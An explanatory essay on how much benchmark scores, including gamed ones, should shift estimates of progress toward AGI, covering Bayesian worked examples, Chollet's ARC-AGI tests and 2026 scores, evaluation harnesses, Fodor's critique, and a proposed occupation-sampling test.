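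Erdil's forecast for 2027 is still ambitious. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The games would be a useful test of Patel's concern about learning. A model that has to play each game millions of times before it can beat it will still have the weakness Patel described in December 2025. If it can master an unfamiliar game in an evening, as many people can, it will have overcome much of that weakness, at least in games.

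## How much should a benchmark score change an estimate of progress toward AGI?

A rise in a benchmark score is good evidence of progress toward AGI only if the rise would have been unlikely without that progress. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much gaming weakens this evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a new model's general ability has risen or that it hasn't. The developer then announces a large jump on a well-known benchmark. The observer believes that such a jump has a probability of 0.9 if general ability rose and 0.2 if it didn't, since luck or a narrow improvement could also produce one. The probability that ability rose is then

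(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

Now suppose the developer trained the model on thousands of tasks made to resemble the benchmark. A jump was then likely even without a rise in general ability, so the second figure goes up from 0.2 to 0.7:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56.

The practice might have raised the first figure as well, but even if it were 1, the result would be only 59%.

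Gaming has removed most of the evidence for progress, but it hasn't produced evidence against progress. The observer started at 50% and is still slightly above that. An observer who started at 80%, because of other good reasons to believe in progress, would end at 84%. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from labs' gaming of benchmarks that AI isn't advancing.

Several gamed scores together can be stronger evidence than one. If jumps on four benchmarks were independent and each had the probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, they would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 73%. But scores are rarely independent, because one purchase of practice tasks can raise four programming scores. In that case, the four jumps should change the estimate little more than one would.

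### When exposed gaming does count against a developer

Deliberate cheating is evidence against a developer's claims if developers with disappointing models are more likely to cheat. Suppose a developer cheats 20% of the time when its model has improved and 50% of the time when it hasn't. Discovering the cheating multiplies the odds that the model improved by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Together with the gamed jump, the odds are 0.4 × 0.9/0.7 = 0.51, which is a probability of 34%. An accidental leak, such as the one that affected Soofi S, doesn't lower the odds in this way because it can happen to good and bad models alike.

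An exposed case of gaming can also refute a particular claim and cast doubt on others. Arena's retest of Llama 4 Maverick showed that Meta's claim to second place didn't apply to the version people could download. It also gave readers reason to distrust the other scores in the announcement. But the episode provided little evidence of whether Llama 4 was better than Llama 3, and very weak evidence about any other company's models.

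The clearest evidence against progress is a gain that disappears when someone retests the model. If a clean retest would show no gain 10% of the time when ability had risen and 80% of the time when it hadn't, a retest that showed no gain would lower the observer's probability that ability had risen from 56% to 14%.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and learning

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, argued in 2019 that a benchmark score is a poor measure of intelligence even when no one has gamed the benchmark. The score measures skill at a task, and developers can raise that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

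Suppose two programs beat the same chess opponent 60% of the time, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. A benchmark of chess skill would give them equal scores. On Chollet's view, the first is far more intelligent because it reached the same skill with much less experience. A fair comparison also has to account for the knowledge built into each program before practice, since an engineer could have given the first one a library of openings.

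The distinction explains why the second probability in the Bayesian example can be so high. If a developer can raise a score by having the model practise for the test, the score would probably have risen even if the model had not become better at learning. To keep that probability low, a test has to use tasks that nobody could have practised.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic commentary, doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This seems right. An AI that learned very quickly but knew nothing couldn't do anyone's job, and one that had practised every existing job but couldn't learn a new one would also fall short of AGI.

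### The design of the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test around this idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and each has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in a puzzle. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the first test and about 300 in the second.

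ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a few simple actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The makers kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public could finish it the first time they played it.

The score depends on how efficiently the player learns. For each level a model completes, it is essentially

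(human moves / model's moves)²,

with a cap for models that beat the human baseline. Moves made while exploring count, so a model that tries everything at random scores badly. Thinking between moves doesn't count.

### Scores from 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 scored 37.6%. By the following July, scores above 90% were available, and ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with figures for the two test setups from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

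| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | – | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
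| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only what it writes down. The adapted setup uses the developer's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long sessions. OpenAI had objected to the official setup, in which its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move.

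The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's standard and adapted scores doesn't mean the adapted score is fake, because the adapted setup contains no hints about the games and any customer would want a model to remember what it was doing. When GPT-6 Astra was allowed different amounts of reasoning, its adapted score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, while its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The standard setup therefore seems to measure note-taking as well as learning.

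The choice of setup changes which company appears to be ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup and trails it by 2 on the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9%, although the same model scored 62.7% on the setup ARC Prize uses to compare companies.

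### How well did the tests resist gaming?

The first two tests were designed to stop models from succeeding with memorised answers, but they did not rule out practice on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A lab could have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. The test puzzles would still be secret, but few would be unfamiliar to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that something like this happened with leading models, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence, it quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to colours by the numbers ARC puzzles use for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

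This shows that Gemini had trained on ARC material, which is public and meant for practice, but not how many points the training added. ARC Prize's annual competition, whose entries run without internet access, gives a better indication of what specialised work can achieve. Its winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier, though the two models may not have faced the same puzzles. A model that small can't hold a useful conversation, so a system can score about 36% with almost no general ability.

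ARC Prize released just 25 ARC-AGI-3 games as a demonstration and made the 110 private ones deliberately different. This precaution was justified because a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Writing a harness for particular games is plainly gaming the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's adapted setup is different because it worked on nearly all of the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

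Some models that do well on ARC-AGI-2 fail almost completely on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the first and 2.55% on the second, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Practice on ARC-style puzzles could explain the difference, but so could a weakness at exploring or remembering, which static puzzles don't test. In either case, their ARC-AGI-2 scores didn't measure how well they learn in general.

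Before scores on the new test jumped, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Predictions like this are valuable because nobody can adjust them to suit the result. However, Chollet also expected the test to last about a year, depending on how much labs "explicitly targeted" it, according to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion. It lasted about six months. Keeping the test's games secret doesn't prevent a lab from training on thousands of similar ones, and OpenAI's training data isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did this.

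GPT-6 Astra's play is strong evidence that it had learned more than a few tricks. It invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, and with the adapted setup it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Even a model that had practised on many other games would have had to work out the rules of these. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress toward generalisation but not AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and a definite goal. An office job has none of these features, so the result is much weaker evidence that the model could learn one.

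### Why a trend line can't show the distance to AGI

The ARC-AGI-3 formula also shows how a scoring method can change the apparent pace of AI progress on a chart. Imagine three models that complete every level. The first takes four times as many moves as a person, the second takes twice as many and the third takes the same number. Because the formula squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, their scores are about 6%, 25% and 100%. Without the squaring, the scores would be 25%, 50% and 100%, and progress would look steadier.

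The makers have also changed the human baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, while the April version of the paper uses a player nearer the middle. If the baseline for a level rises from 10 moves to 14, a model that takes 20 moves scores 49% instead of 25% without playing any better.

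Most benchmarks have a less visible version of this problem. Their scores are the percentage of tasks solved, which depends on how many easy and hard tasks the makers included. If 60 of 100 mathematics problems require the same technique, a model that learns it can gain 60 points at once. A score of 50% doesn't mean the model is halfway to replacing mathematicians, and a ten-point gain near the bottom may represent more or less progress than one near the top.

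Combining benchmarks into an index doesn't supply a unit for measuring progress toward AGI. Epoch AI's index first gave GPT-5 a value of about 2.7 and later, after a change of scale, 150, but neither number is a fraction of the way to AGI. METR's time horizon has a natural unit, hours, but that doesn't solve the problem either. Each time the horizon doubles, it grows by as many hours as it had in total before, yet few people would conclude that the latest model represents half of all progress in AI. Test makers also tend to write questions that separate current models, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on which tests they build.

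For the same reason, a trend line can't show what percentage of the way to AGI the field has come, and it is weak evidence that progress is speeding up. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before depends on a point on the index representing roughly the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.

A score without units can still rank models. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change their order, so a newer model that beats an older one on a sound test is probably better at that kind of task. Changing the scales also can't erase a broad improvement, such as a model beating its predecessor at proving theorems, repairing software, exploring unfamiliar games and finishing freelance projects. The tests have to be different enough, since twenty benchmarks that all resemble exams may provide only a few independent pieces of evidence. A milestone, such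 as a proof that mathematicians had sought for a century, can be recognized without a scale.

### Fodor's case against benchmarks

In 2025 the researcher James Fodor argued that benchmarks are a poor measure of general competence, even for comparing models. He compared training for benchmarks to coaching people for IQ tests, which raises their scores but makes the scores worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks. He added that a task that requires intelligence in people may not require it in a machine. Chess programs, for example, play very well but can't do anything else. Few benchmark makers try to show that their scores predict useful work, although they need to for this reason.

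Fodor also cited studies that made small changes to tasks. In one, changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems lowered models' scores by 1 to 9 points, and adding irrelevant information lowered them by up to 65. In another, the 2018 language model BERT was nearly perfect at logic problems generated the same way as its training problems. When researchers generated the problems slightly differently, its accuracy on the harder ones fell almost to chance. Fodor concluded that language models pick up superficial patterns instead of learning how a problem works. He saw little reason to expect the new reasoning models to be much better.

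The main reply is that later models have often overcome such failures. In the same study, irrelevant information lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by 17 points, a much smaller drop than those of the worst-affected models. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported ARC Prize's analysis of 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even on the standard setup, so those errors were not permanent limits of language models.

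One weakness of this reply is that developers can train on examples of a failure once critics publish it, so its disappearance may show only that the model has learned that type of question. The stronger reply is that models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is very hard to explain if they learn only superficial patterns. Even this reply doesn't fully answer Fodor, who counts automated theorem proving among the things a machine can do without general intelligence.

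Fodor was therefore right that a high score doesn't establish general competence, but too pessimistic about what language models could learn. His method of altering the questions remains useful if testers apply it to current models and keep the altered questions secret until the test. *Humanity's First Exam* similarly tested models on closely related versions of a question.

### Could a benchmark for AGI exist?

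Any fixed test will have trouble detecting AGI because developers can prepare for the test. Aguilera Briones identifies another difficulty, which depends on how AGI is defined. A definition based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet it, while a definition based on learning can be so closely tied to one kind of puzzle that its benchmark measures only skill at that kind of puzzle.

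ARC Prize's series of tests is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so each time AI closes the gap on one test, the makers look for another that is easy for people but not for AI. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. On this approach, AGI would have arrived when skilled test makers keep trying but can no longer find a task that is easy for people but not for AI. But they might also fail because they lack imagination, or because AI's remaining weaknesses appear only over months of work and don't fit into a test.

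A more direct benchmark would test the model in a random sample of jobs. If AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, including new kinds, testers could draw 40 occupations at random from a complete list and place the model in a real workplace for each. It would get the same training as a new employee, and the employer would judge its work after a few months. To test learning, some of the jobs would need to use tools or procedures invented after the model's own training ended.

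A model that could do 90% of occupations would have about a 1.5% chance of passing all 40 (0.9⁴⁰), so a perfect result would be strong evidence that a model could do more than 90%. But a model that could do 98% of occupations would still fail at least one of the 40 more than half the time, so testers might reasonably allow one or two failures.

Such a test would be slow and very expensive, and the model might be obsolete before the test ended. But it would be difficult to game. A developer that didn't know which jobs the test would include could prepare only by making its model good at nearly all of them and quick to learn the rest, which is what the test is supposed to measure.
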